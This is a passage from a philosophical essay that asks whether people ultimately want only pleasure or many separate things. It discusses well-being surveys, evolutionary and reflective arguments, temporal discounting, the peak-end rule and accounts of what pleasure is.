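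Benjamin and colleagues have since revised the study, but their abstract still puts family, money and health first, "not necessarily in this order". In the 2025 version, they suggested that theories of well-being may overemphasise happiness. They now describe happiness, life satisfaction and meaning as all important, though aspects of family well-being, health and financial security still have the highest marginal utilities.

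### Healthy children and happy parents

The survey's instructions seem to rule out one way a hedonist might explain these numbers, which is that people want healthy children because sick children make them miserable. According to the *Web Appendix for "What Do People Want?"* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), respondents read that each option changes only one aspect of their lives over the next year and leaves all the others, including "how happy you feel", as they were. A parent who follows the instructions must imagine her child becoming healthier without feeling any happier, less anxious or less sad herself. If she wanted only pleasure and freedom from pain, she would have no reason to give up even one point of happiness for that improvement.

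Many respondents may not have followed the instruction, because it is hard to imagine a child's recovery without the relief. They could tick a box to say that a decision made no sense, and one reason they could give was that two aspects "go hand in hand". The high value they placed on financial security also suggests that they didn't follow the instruction. If Nora's health, home, worries and family's happiness all stayed the same, more financial security would do little for her that year, so people who valued it highly were probably thinking of what it protects.

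Suppose parents did include the happiness they expected from a healthier child. In the main estimates, one point of children's health is worth 33 to 42 points of "how happy you feel". If happiness alone explained this, a three-point improvement in a child's health would have to raise a parent from the lowest possible happiness to the highest.

The hedonist has two better answers. First, the survey includes feelings other than happiness, and Benjamin and colleagues name "the absence of worry in your life" as one of the aspects people valued most. A child's health could affect a parent's worry, sadness and enjoyment all at once. Second, the instruction covers only the next year, and a parent might expect a healthier child to make her happier for decades. Both answers reduce the gap, but they assume respondents added up many years of feelings while comparing changes of a few points.

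It is also possible that parents chose their children's health automatically, without thinking about the size of the change. In that case the ratio of 67 doesn't measure what one point is worth, and neither side can use it. A better test would hide an outcome from the parents, as the experiment on handwritten notes hid some facts from the person they concerned. Parents could choose between a stated increase in their own happiness and better health, which they would never learn about, for a grown-up child who has moved away.

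### Why these numbers are not the weights on a property list

A marginal utility depends on how much a person already has, but a property list has to rank histories in which she has much more or much less. Suppose Nora and Paul both value their physical health at 100 times the natural logarithm of its rating. Paul rates his health at 20 and Nora rates hers at 80, so one more point is worth about 5 units to Paul and about 1.25 to Nora. A survey would show Paul caring four times as much about improving his health, although their preferences are identical. In an additive utility function, both would have the same subvalue function for health.

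Parents seem to think this way about their children's education. Kundu (2026), in *Essays on the Development and Measurement of Human Capital*, surveyed 3,404 parents at five private schools in India and found that, on average, they preferred to improve the skills their children were weaker in. This doesn't mean they thought those skills mattered more.

A low figure can therefore mean either that people have plenty of something or that they don't value it much. Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents which of these reasons usually explains why the people they know don't want more of each aspect. Marginal utility tended to fall more steeply as people's own ratings rose when respondents said people mostly had plenty of the aspect, and to fall less steeply or even rise when they said people mostly didn't value it. Someone who loves excitement, for example, may arrange her life to get a lot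 of it and still want more.

The instructions to respondents also help explain the low figures for social justice and social trust. For aspects that concern a whole community or country, respondents were told to consider only themselves and their loved ones. They were to imagine moving to one of two copies of Earth, both of which would continue to exist whatever they chose, so the choice would affect nobody else. If Nora wants courts to be fair for the sake of strangers, she was supposed to leave that desire out of her answers. The 2025 version nevertheless takes the low value of such public goods as a sign that altruistic concerns carry less weight than family and security.

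The 126 aspects are also not 126 separate entries in a property list. The top ten include "the overall well-being of your family", "your family living a wonderful life" and "the happiness of you and your family", which are close to being one item. Benjamin and colleagues compare such aspects to bundles of fruit. They can estimate the value of a bag of two bananas and four oranges without knowing the value of one banana. Because the aspects overlap, adding up all 126 figures would count a family's happiness several times, just as the renter counted her commute several times when comparing flats.

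Happiness may itself combine several items on the list. *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers disagree about whether people's answers to questions about happiness and satisfaction describe only their own lives or also their families', and whether the answers cover the present or a lifetime. If some people count their children's troubles when they rate their own happiness, the survey doesn't cleanly separate pleasure and pain, the hedonist's two entries, from the rest of the list.

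Sorting the items into groups shortens the list but doesn't determine how many items it should have. The software found fourteen groups, and Benjamin and colleagues made fifteen by hand. Both methods used only the wording of the aspects, so neither shows which groups people want for their own sake. Someone might value work only for the income, or sleep only because tiredness is unpleasant.

### Answers that look good

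Children's health ranked first and having a higher income than one's neighbours ranked near the bottom, which matches what most people would like others to think they care about. To see how much the wish to look good affected the answers, Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents whether someone would play down their desire for each aspect because admitting it might look bad. Aspects that were more embarrassing to want tended to have lower estimated marginal utilities, and embarrassment accounted for 15% of the variation among aspects.

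That can still make a large difference between extremes. On the fitted line, the least embarrassing aspect has a marginal utility about fifteen times that of the most embarrassing one. Removing the whole relationship leaves the order of the aspects much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94. In the revised version, Benjamin and colleagues give a range for each aspect. At one end they take people's answers at face value, and at the other they correct for social desirability, probably too much. Parents may be proud to say they care about their children's health and also care about it more than anything else, so removing everything that sounds good would remove some real preferences.

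The question about embarrassment covers only whether people hide desires that look bad, but they may also exaggerate desires that look good. If such exaggeration were common, we would expect generosity and duty to rank high, but "you doing your duty" came 103rd out of 126 and "you feeling generous" came 107th.

Benjamin and colleagues defend the use of imaginary choices by citing research on beef steaks. When no money was involved, people overstated what they would pay for a steak, but not how much extra they would pay for a better one. But a steak is much easier to imagine than a slightly healthier child, and people have practice buying steaks.

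### How much people differ

The respondents were American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Compared with the whole country, more of them had been to college, more were under 50 or unemployed, and fewer were Black or Hispanic or had high incomes. The main estimates also depend on the minority who were willing to complete nine further rounds of questions.

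The averages for different groups in this sample were surprisingly similar. The only clear difference between men and women was that women put more value on not feeling anxious. Older people gave more weight to their physical health, and Black respondents gave more weight to not being discriminated against. Democrats cared more about women being treated fairly, and Republicans cared more about having their culture and traditions honoured. Income and education made no clear difference. The sample's composition is therefore less of a concern when drawing conclusions about Americans, but these results are little evidence about people in other countries.

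Individuals within each group differed much more. They disagreed most about aspects involving partners and children, and least about broad measures such as happiness and life satisfaction. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that someone one standard deviation above the typical person would value such a measure only about 1.8 to 2.6 times as much. A hedonist could cite this as some support, since nearly everyone gives happiness a moderate value while other priorities vary. But if people wanted only happiness, and had kept everything else fixed, no other aspect would have had any value.

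Some of the variation may come from what people are used to. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between being happy and being physically healthy. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people were more likely to choose healthy ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people mainly wanted more of what they lacked. Perhaps happy people are happy partly because they value happiness more and have arranged their lives around it, or perhaps people prefer the kind of life they already know, as many did when they imagined leaving the experience machine.

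## Where many separate desires could come from, and whether reflection would reduce them

Surveys of the trade-offs people would make don't explain why people want so many things. An explanation would bear on which of the two hypotheses is right, because if human desires come from a process that tends to produce many separate ones, we should expect long property lists before seeing any survey results.

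### How selection could produce many desires

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary explanation in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Natural selection favours whatever increases inclusive fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes in later generations, including copies that its relatives pass on. Yet nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and people who learn about it rarely make it their goal. The argument has five steps:

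1. What an animal does now affects its reproduction through a long chain of causes. Eating sweet food in autumn lets it store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer.
2. Animals can't foresee the whole chain. Selection therefore favoured brains that found certain nearby things rewarding, because those things had usually led to more descendants. They included sweet food, sex, building nests, helping siblings, forming alliances and discovering important truths.
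3. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. This required a much smaller change to the brain than replacing every drive with a single desire for descendants.
4. None of these drives refers to reproduction, so they persist when they no longer serve it. People use contraception, eat chocolate and listen to Bach.
5. The drives don't refer to one another either. A taste for sugar and a liking for puzzles each spread because of its own past effects, so nothing guarantees that they are desires for the same thing.

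Yudkowsky thinks an animal could survive without many drives. One that wanted only descendants would still eat if it knew that starving animals don't leave any. It would also explore without a particular reason if it knew that exploring had usually been useful. But it would need a great deal of knowledge that biologists acquired only recently. Separate drives were easier for natural selection to produce, because selection makes small changes to existing brains and can't redesign them.

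In the third step, planning how to get rewards could mean two things. Nora may want sweet food, Paul's company and knowledge for their own sake, and feel pleasure when she gets them. Or she may want only pleasure for its own sake, and seek these things because selection made them pleasant. Either way, she would eat chocolate and use contraception. The evolutionary story explains why so many things attract people, but it doesn't show whether people have many ultimate desires or one that many things satisfy.

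The two possibilities imply different choices when someone can have the pleasure without the thing that normally causes it. Yudkowsky recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would one day give people the joy of scientific discovery, and that taking them would be more fun than doing science. Yudkowsky replied that he would never take them. Someone who wanted only pleasure would have no reason to refuse. But his reply is the same kind of evidence as a refusal to enter the experience machine, and it is open to the same doubts. The evolutionary argument still needs evidence like this to support the step from many rewards to many ultimate desires.

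### Whether selection would have settled for a desire for pleasure

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson tried to fill this gap with evolutionary reasoning alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, most evolutionary arguments about altruism aim to show that people are unlikely to care about others for those others' sake. Sober and Wilson argue the opposite for parents. They compare a hedonistic parent, who helps her child only because its troubles distress her, with one who wants the child to do well for its own sake.

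Selection could favour one kind of parent over the other if her psychology were easier to produce from what ancestors already had, used less energy, or made her look after her child more reliably. Sober and Wilson see no important difference in the first two respects, so their case depends on reliability. Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, rejects four arguments they give for thinking that the hedonistic parent would be less reliable.

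One possible failure is that she might notice her child's trouble but not feel distressed. Stich answers that natural selection has relied on feelings in equally urgent situations. For example, people could have had an ultimate desire to protect themselves whenever they believe they are in danger, without needing fear, but they have fear instead, even though it must sometimes fail to appear.

The distress also has to be strong enough. A hedonistic parent must feel worse about her child's hunger than about missing a bowl of ice cream, and Sober and Wilson think this would take "tricky engineering". Stich compares this with fear of a tiger, which has to be much stronger than the fear of stubbing a toe while running away, and selection solved that problem. The philosopher Edouard Machery adds that the other kind of parent presents a similar problem, because she wants many things and her desire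 for her child's welfare has to be stronger than most of her other desires.

Sober and Wilson also argue that a second motive would serve as a backup. In the earlier illustration of their argument, adding a desire that works nine times in ten raised helping from 81 cases in 100 to about 98. Stich objects that backups have drawbacks, and that people manage with one heart and one liver. The more reliable the hedonistic motive already is, the smaller those drawbacks must be for selection to favor the extra desire. In this example, they must reduce the number of descendants by less than about 17% of what helping in every case would add. If the hedonistic motive already works in 99 cases out of 100, the extra desire raises the total only to 99.9, so the limit falls to 0.9%.

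Stich takes the argument from learning most seriously. The hedonistic parent helps her child because she believes that helping will relieve her own distress. If she helps and still feels terrible, she may conclude that helping doesn't relieve her distress, and stop. A parent who wants her child to be well for its own sake doesn't need that belief to keep helping.

But some states that work like beliefs don't respond to evidence. People follow the rules of their language without being able to state them, and believing a mistaken theory of grammar doesn't change how they speak. Stich calls such states sub-doxastic, or below the level of belief. People use them in reasoning but can't detect them by introspection, and other beliefs hardly affect them. A hedonistic parent's unshakeable assumption that helping will make her feel better could be a state of this kind. Stich claims only that Sober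 and Wilson haven't ruled this out.

Suppose such a parent can choose between a history in which her child recovers and one in which the child stays ill but a drug keeps the parent cheerful. If no evidence about the drug can change her assumption, she will choose the recovery. Anyone who defines preferences by what people are disposed to choose would put "my child is well" on the parent's list of properties. Stich would still call her desire for the child to be well instrumental, because a desire to feel better produced it.

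Sober and Wilson face a further difficulty, because they also think that no psychological experiment, including Batson's experiments on helping, has refuted hedonism. Hedonists can always describe a parent who acts exactly like a loving one but wants only to feel better. If so, there was little selection for the loving parent over the other, since selection acts on parents' behavior rather than their motives.

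Parental care is also the case most favourable to them. A parent who neglects her child may leave no descendants, while someone who feels incurious for an afternoon loses very little. Even if their argument works, it adds only the welfare of one's children to the list. To add knowledge or beauty, we would have to show that a desire for pleasure alone would also have failed often enough in those cases, and with serious enough effects on reproduction.

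### A test of fifteen evolved motives

If people have many separate drives, psychologists might be able to detect them. Aunger, Foster and Curtis (2021), in *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, asked what problems human ancestors had to solve and postulated a motive for each: lust, hunger, comfort, fear, disgust, attraction (trying to arouse sexual interest), love, nurture, hoarding, creating, affiliation, status, justice, curiosity and play. They wrote ten statements for each motive, such as "I love to learn new skills" for play. They asked 510 people, who matched the population of the United Kingdom in age, gender and region, how much they agreed with each of the 150 statements.

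Their method, confirmatory factor analysis, tests whether people's answers vary together in a proposed pattern. If curiosity is a separate motive, someone who agrees more than most people with one statement about curiosity should tend to agree more with the others. Two numbers measure how well the pattern fits the answers. The comparative fit index (CFI) is close to 0 if the model fits hardly better than assuming that all the answers are unrelated, and 1 if it fits perfectly. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining error, so lower is better.

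| Model | CFI (good if at least 0.9) | RMSEA (good if at most 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 motives, 150 statements | 0.317 | 0.138 |
| 14 motives, without comfort | 0.736 | 0.088 |
| 14 motives, best three statements for each | 0.866 | 0.063 |

The original model fitted badly, and removing comfort improved the fit a lot, but no version met the CFI standard. The shortest version met the RMSEA standard, but Aunger and colleagues chose its statements using the same answers, which makes the fit look better than it would in a new sample. They conclude that they confirmed fourteen of the fifteen motives, but the evidence is weaker than that. Some of the fourteen are also hard to tell apart, with estimated correlations of 0.87 between play and curiosity and 0.82 between attraction and status.

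People who reason from evolution don't all arrive at the same list. Aunger and colleagues compare theirs with three others that psychologists derived partly from evolution, and none of the three includes hoarding or creating, which are both on theirs. Lists of motives from other sources vary just as much. Henry Murray proposed 23 needs in 1938, and Steven Reiss and Susan Havercamp proposed 16 basic desires sixty years later.

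A perfect fit would still not have shown that people want these things for their own sake. Many of the statements that best identified a motive are about enjoyment, such as "I really enjoy every bite of what I eat" and "I get a lot of pleasure from discovering how things work". A population of hedonists who differed in how much they enjoyed food, sex and learning would show the same pattern. The method also detects only differences between people, so if everyone wanted their friends to stay alive equally strongly, statements about that desire would form no pattern. The number of factors is therefore a poor guide to the length of anyone's property list.

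### Things first wanted as means

People may also acquire ultimate desires during their lives. In the 1930s, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that people often keep wanting something after the original reason for wanting it has gone, which he called the functional autonomy of motives. A man who went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after becoming a rich banker. A craftsman may take great care over his work even when neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on it.

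If he was right, natural selection didn't have to produce every desire separately. Someone who wanted only food, comfort and company as a baby could come to want many other things for their own sake, depending on what she had to do to get the first three. We would also expect people's lists to differ, since people have had to do different things to get what they wanted.

The examples don't prove that the banker has a new ultimate desire. He may now enjoy the sea itself, and so want it for a different pleasure from the one his wages used to buy. Or he may return to the harbour out of habit. The hedonistic explanation would be less convincing if he still wanted to sail after becoming sure he would enjoy it no more than staying at home.

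John Stuart Mill accepted that people who first want money for what it buys can come to want it for itself. He tried to reconcile this with hedonism by saying that money had become part of their happiness. But he had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and money is neither. If he meant that a miser enjoys being rich, the miser's ultimate desire is still for pleasure. If he meant that having money is part of what the miser ultimately wants, then pleasure and the absence of pain are not the only things people ultimately want.

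### What a person would keep after reflection

Even if evolution and learning have given Nora dozens of ultimate desires, she might give most of them up if she thought about them carefully enough. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about ethics and decision theory, argues that the evolutionary explanation describes the drives people have now but not what they would value in reflective equilibrium, the state someone reaches by adjusting her principles and particular judgements until they agree. In that state, Nora might decide that many of her present drives are mere behaviour and don't count as values.

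For example, many people dislike the idea of a future in which everyone happily repeats one activity forever, which suggests that they value variety or challenge. Dai shares the aversion but, on reflection, can find little behind it except a wish to be seen as the kind of person who likes a challenge, and doesn't want to base a preference on that. Dai also thinks that anyone who wants to count an intuition as a value has the burden of proof. By that standard, Nora needs a reason to let her aversion to an easy life determine how she ranks histories, not just the lack of a reason to drop it.

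Defenders of the long list have replied that some values are self-reinforcing. If Nora values variety, she will use that value when she decides whether to keep it, and she will see a life without variety as a loss. She is more likely to endorse a value that tends to survive her scrutiny in this way. Beliefs can also be self-reinforcing, which is no evidence that they are true, but the question here is which values Nora would endorse, not whether they are correct.

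Another reply is that a short list would be a remarkable coincidence. There are vastly more long lists than short ones, and the human brain contains a lot of accidental detail, so we shouldn't expect everything in it to reduce to one or two principles. Dai answers that some of the detail obviously doesn't matter. Nobody thinks that a person's Tourette's tics or susceptibility to gambling addiction express her values. Once we exclude these, we need a way to decide how much of the rest to exclude, and counting possible lists doesn't provide one.

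The result may also depend on where a person starts. Someone convinced that values ought to be simple will look for reasons to discard whatever doesn't fit, and may end up with very few. Someone who distrusts simplifying their values this way will discard much less. Both could reason without making mistakes. If so, there is no general answer to how many things people would value after reflection, and Dai's objection succeeds against anyone who says that everybody's list must stay long.

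Reflection could shorten a person's list without reducing it to pleasure and pain. Nora may decide that she no longer cares about outshining her colleagues, and still want Paul to be well. If she drops thirty of her forty ultimate desires, her list is much shorter but still includes more than pleasure and pain. Hedonists need to explain why reflection would remove every desire except those about pleasure and pain.

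### Whether evolution discredits everything except pleasure

Evolutionary debunking arguments might supply that reason. Dale and Saad (2024) explain them in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, a paper about which values to give AI systems, with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have any justification for it. In debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It shaped people's values according to how those values affected reproduction, whether or not the things people valued were really valuable, so the fact that people value something is no evidence that it is valuable.

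Some philosophers apply the argument to everything people value, and others only to some values, such as retribution or a preference for one's own species. A hedonist could also use it selectively, by arguing that people value friendship, status and knowledge because ancestors who valued them left more descendants, and that people would value these things even if none of them were good in itself. If Nora accepted this, she might stop wanting them except as sources of pleasure.

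To exempt pleasure, the hedonist needs some other way of knowing that it is good. Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023), argues that we observe its goodness directly. In her view, analytic hedonism, "intrinsically good" means having the positive quality that pleasant experiences share, and "intrinsically bad" means having the negative quality of unpleasant ones. She imagines a scientist listing all the qualities of conscious experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". If Rawlette is right, Nora feels the badness of her toothache rather than inferring it from an evolved opinion about toothaches.

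But selection may have produced that conviction as well. Animals that avoided injury left more descendants, so we would expect people to be certain that pain is bad, whether or not it is. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that pain is a sensation that creatures unreflectively treat as a reason to do whatever will stop it, and that its badness depends on this attitude. If so, pain is bad in the same way that losing a friend is bad for someone who cares about him, and hedonists cannot exempt it from the argument about selection.

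Rawlette replies that the badness of pain is part of the experience and more than a tendency to avoid it. Some patients who have taken morphine or had certain brain operations still feel the sensation of pain but no longer find it bad. People can also pull away from something harmful by reflex without feeling any pain. She describes how the surgeon Paul Brand tried to help people whose hands and feet were numb from leprosy. He gave them gloves and socks with sensors that signalled when they were injuring themselves, but they ignored the signals. When he tried a system that caused real pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, they switched it off.

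These cases make it plausible that pain includes a distinct feeling that people want to stop. Brand's patients apparently wanted to stop it even when it was protecting them, which is good evidence that freedom from pain belongs on their lists. But the cases don't show that the feeling is bad in any sense beyond being unpleasant and unwanted. Knowing how pain evolved gives Nora no reason to doubt that her tooth hurts, but it might give her a reason to doubt the further judgement that the hurt is objectively bad, which the hedonist's exemption depends on.

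Even if the exemption holds, Rawlette's observation shows only that pleasure is good. The claim that nothing else is good still depends on debunking, which threatens desires only if they rest on beliefs about what is objectively valuable. Nora may want Paul to be well without any theory about why it matters. Dale and Saad compare the view that values depend on people's attitudes with the ordinary view of etiquette. A different history would have produced different table manners, but this doesn't show that people are mistaken about the ones they have. Yudkowsky similarly asks "So what?" about the fact that evolution gave him his tastes.

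Some people want certain things only because they think them objectively good, and a debunking argument could change what they want. But it might not turn them into psychological hedonists. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use evolution to discredit the special importance people give to their own interests, while defending concern for everyone. Rawlette argues that pain gives anyone who can relieve it a reason to do so, no matter whose pain it is. If Nora accepted all of this, pleasure and pain might be the only kinds of thing left on her list. But she would want Paul to be free from pain for his own sake, so psychological hedonism would still be false of her.

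## What a hedonist's own list would have to contain

Even if Nora wants only her own pleasure and freedom from pain, we can't rank world histories for her, because they contain different pleasures and pains at different times. In an online discussion, one utilitarian gave his utility function as "maximize pleasure minus pain". The mathematician Stuart Armstrong replied that this left two undefined terms instead of one. He thought people who accept this formula are following a complicated utility function that they have left mostly unspecified. He saw nothing wrong with that, but denied that their function is better than a more varied one on grounds of simplicity. Whether he is right depends on how much Nora would have to add to the formula, and on whether the additions would bring in anything besides pleasure and pain.

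### Pleasure today and pleasure tomorrow

A desire for pleasure is a desire for pleasure today, pleasure tomorrow, and so on. If Nora has forty years to live, she has about 14,600 days to consider. Suppose each day has one of eleven levels, from −5 for a very unpleasant day to 5 for a very pleasant one. Her remaining days could then follow any of 11 to the power of 14,600 sequences of levels, and she needs a way to rank them all.

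Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes two conditions that simplify the task. The first is strong separability, which here means that how Nora ranks the pleasures of some days doesn't depend on the other days. By Debreu's theorem, the value of a stream is then the sum of its days' values, with a separate subvalue function for each day. If a neutral day scores zero, each function needs ten numbers, so Nora needs 146,000.

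The other condition is stationarity. Nora's preferences are stationary if her choice between two streams stays the same when both start a day later and she puts the same day in front of each. Suppose a day's value is proportional to its pleasure, and she is indifferent between 1 unit today and 2 units tomorrow. By stationarity, she is also indifferent between 1 unit tomorrow and 2 units the day after. Each day's pleasure therefore counts half as much as the previous day's. In general, if p1 is today's pleasure, p2 is tomorrow's, and so on, the value of a stream is

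U = V(p1) + δ × V(p2) + δ² × V(p3) + ...

The same function V now applies to every day, and the number δ sets how much weight Nora gives to later pleasures. If δ is below 1, they count for less. She needs eleven numbers (ten for V and one for δ) instead of 146,000.

Those eleven numbers can make a large difference. Here are three short streams with the same total pleasure, scored on the assumption that V(p) is simply p:

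| Pleasure on three days | δ = 1 | δ = ½ | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 2.75 | 17 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 4.25 | 11 |

When δ is ½, the rising stream scores 1 + ½ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 2.75. Someone whose δ is above 1 prefers this stream to the others, as would a hedonist who likes lives that get better over time.

Real people often violate stationarity. Someone may prefer 10 units of pleasure today to 11 tomorrow, but prefer 11 units in five days to 10 in four. If her preferences keep this form, she will change her mind when the fourth day comes. Schwarz mentions that people commonly want their future selves to study and exercise, but choose burgers and television for today. A hedonist can describe this pattern with one more number. If Nora multiplies all pleasure after today by 0.8, she values 11 units tomorrow at 8.8 and prefers 10 today. But she still prefers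 11 units in five days, which she also values at 8.8, to 10 in four, which she values at 8.

A list of 14,600 daily pleasures contains only one kind of entry, and a short rule gives the weight of every entry, whereas no such rule exists for a diverse list. If we know how much Nora values an evening with friends today and how much she discounts the future, we can work out how much she values such an evening next month. But we can't work out from this how much she values knowledge or a fair trial. Each of those needs its own subvalue function.

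The passage of time is therefore neither a particular problem nor an advantage for hedonism. Someone who wants twenty kinds of thing can use the same method, with twenty functions and a discount rate.

A hedonist may also care about how her pleasures are arranged. Suppose Nora prefers four days at level 5 to days at 9, 1, 9 and 1, although both add up to 20. The shape of V could explain this. If V is the square root of pleasure, the steady days score about 8.9 and the others 8. But suppose she also dislikes frequent changes, and so prefers both 9, 9, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 9, 9 to 9, 1, 9, 1. If higher levels are better, the first preference requires δ to be below 1 and the second requires it to be above 1, so the formula can't produce both. Schwarz suggests that someone like this also has a basic desire for her pleasure to be constant. That desire adds an entry to her list, though the list still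 concerns only pleasure.

### Adding up moments

Pleasure also changes within a day. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out when the moments of an experience can be added up. They call the pleasure or distress of a single moment its instant utility, and the overall pleasure of an episode its total utility. Apart from a technical requirement of continuity, they need three conditions:

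- Adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, doesn't change an episode's total utility.
- Making a moment more pleasant never lowers the total.
- Replacing part of an episode with something of higher total utility raises the total for the whole.

They prove that these conditions hold exactly when episodes are ranked by the sum over time of some function v, which assigns a value to each moment's pleasure or pain. The function gives neutral moments a value of zero and never falls as pleasure rises.

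The function v is necessary because the ratings may only rank moments from better to worse. Ten minutes of pain at −8 and twenty minutes at −4 both come to −80 if we multiply the ratings by the time. But pain at −8 may be far more than twice as bad as pain at −4. If v(−8) is −20 and v(−4) is −4, the totals are −200 and −80. We can add the ratings themselves only if it is also true that raising the ratings in two episodes by the same amount, for the same length of time, never changes which episode is better.

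The condition about replacing parts is a form of separability, and it would be implausible for activities. Whether a strenuous walk is better than an afternoon with a book depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues answer that instant utility already includes such effects, since a walk after tennis is less pleasant. This is an advantage of hedonism, because someone who wanted walks and books for their own sake might need an extra entry for each way these activities interact.

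The theory also implies that the order of the moments doesn't matter, so it doesn't allow discounting. Kahneman and colleagues defend this by pointing out that nobody has to assess an episode's total from any particular date, whereas a person making a decision is closer to some outcomes than to others. Nora could therefore accept their total as a measure of how much pleasure an episode contains and still care more about this week than next year. They also decline to endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain govern all action. Their theory applies only where "a separate value judgment" has made pleasure the relevant standard.

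### The sum of the pain or the memory of it

People don't always choose the episode with the least total pain. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial added 30 seconds in which the water gradually warmed to 15°C, which most students found less painful but still unpleasant. Half the students had the short trial first. The experimenter then asked which trial they wanted to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the long one. In a second experiment, in which students didn't have to rate their pain during the trials, 24 of 37 (65%) chose the long one.

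If the students had been trying to minimise their total pain, none of them should have chosen the long trial, because it contained all the pain of the short one and more. The results better fit the peak-end rule, according to which people judge a past experience by the average of its most intense moment and its last moments, and mostly ignore how long it lasted. Among the 21 students whose pain clearly fell as the water warmed, the average pain rating was 8.5 out of 14 after 60 seconds and 4.4 at the end. If 8.5 was also roughly the peak, the rule gives 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45 for the long one. Seventeen of these students chose the long trial, compared with only five of the eleven whose pain hardly fell.

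The students seem to have wanted less pain and misjudged which trial involved less of it, so it doesn't follow that people ultimately want a low average of the peak and the end. The students tended to say, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the students disliked their memory of the long trial less, not that they were willing to suffer for a better memory. They doubt that anyone would have kept his hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. When people compare descriptions of a short and a long trial side by side, almost all choose the short one.

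The peak-end rule also doesn't describe every memory. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and people's later judgements. Duration had almost no effect, but the average of the whole experience predicted those judgements about as well as the peak and end did. Mah and Bernstein's *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) found no sign of the rule when 988 people aged 2 to 97 judged pleasant experiences such as receiving small gifts. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which people judging a whole day largely ignored how it ended. A hedonist who made the peak-end rule part of Nora's utility function would be relying on a pattern that appears in some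 studies but not others.

Memories can still matter to a hedonist because of their effects. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, describes a trial in which doctors ended some colonoscopies by leaving the instrument still for a short time. The patients remembered the longer procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to return for another. Armitage objects to doctors doing this without telling patients, and adds that telling them might spoil the effect. If Nora knows all this and chooses the longer procedure because a bad memory would trouble her for years, or keep her from a test that could spare her a painful illness, she is still adding up moments, including the later ones that the memory affects.

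It would be different if she wanted a good memory, or a life she could look back on with approval, whatever the sum of her feelings. Kahneman came to think that most people do. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) quotes a 2018 interview in which he said he had become convinced that "people don't want to be happy" from moment to moment. He thought they want to be satisfied with the story they tell about their lives. Someone can be satisfied with a life of mostly unpleasant days, so this satisfaction would be a new entry on the list. The cold-water experiment is poor evidence that people want it, however, because the students seem to have been mistaken about pain.

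### Whether all pleasures feel alike

We need to know what pleasures are before we can add them up. In *Varieties of Hedonism* (2002), David Sobel distinguishes three accounts. On the first, pleasure is a sensation, like a tickle. On the second, which Henry Sidgwick held, it is any feeling that a person regards as desirable while she has it. On the third, which Richard Brandt proposed, taking pleasure in an experience is wanting it to continue for its own sake.

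If pleasure is a single sensation, we can compare a meal with a concert by how much of that sensation each produces. But pleasures seem too varied to share one sensation. Sobel's examples include walking barefoot through grass with someone you love, winning a tense tennis match, eating a good burger and working through a philosophical problem. Sidgwick looked for a feeling common to all pleasures, and the only thing he found in common was that he regarded them as desirable.

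Sobel gives two further arguments against the view that all pleasures share a common sensation. First, people can like or dislike any familiar sensation, depending on the circumstances, but it would be odd to dislike pleasure itself. Second, strong sensations usually distract us. The philosopher William Alston pointed out that if the pleasure of playing the piano were a sensation, it should get harder to concentrate on the music as the pleasure grew, but it gets easier.

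Nelson (2020) makes the strongest case on the other side in *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*. He holds that all pleasures feel the same in some respect, that this is what makes them pleasures, and that the same is true of pains. On his view, the size of a pleasure or pain depends only on its intensity and duration, and a person's welfare is the sum of her pleasures minus the sum of her pains. Nelson's view is about what is good for people, but a psychological hedonist could use the same account of pleasure.

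Nelson asks readers to pinch their arm harder and harder until they notice mild pain. They notice it at least partly by how it feels. He thinks the best explanation is that pains share a feeling, which people detect much as they detect a colour by sight. He replies to Sidgwick that failing to find a common feeling by introspection is evidence against it only if introspection is reliable enough to find one, and that nobody has shown that it is.

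The common feeling need not be a separate sensation. Nelson considers the view that pleasantness is like loudness. A trumpet and a waterfall sound different, but each is loud to some degree, and nobody hears the loudness as an extra sound. This would explain why enjoying the piano doesn't distract the pianist. It also makes Sidgwick's failure less surprising, since people can recognise a friend's voice without being able to say what makes it recognisable.

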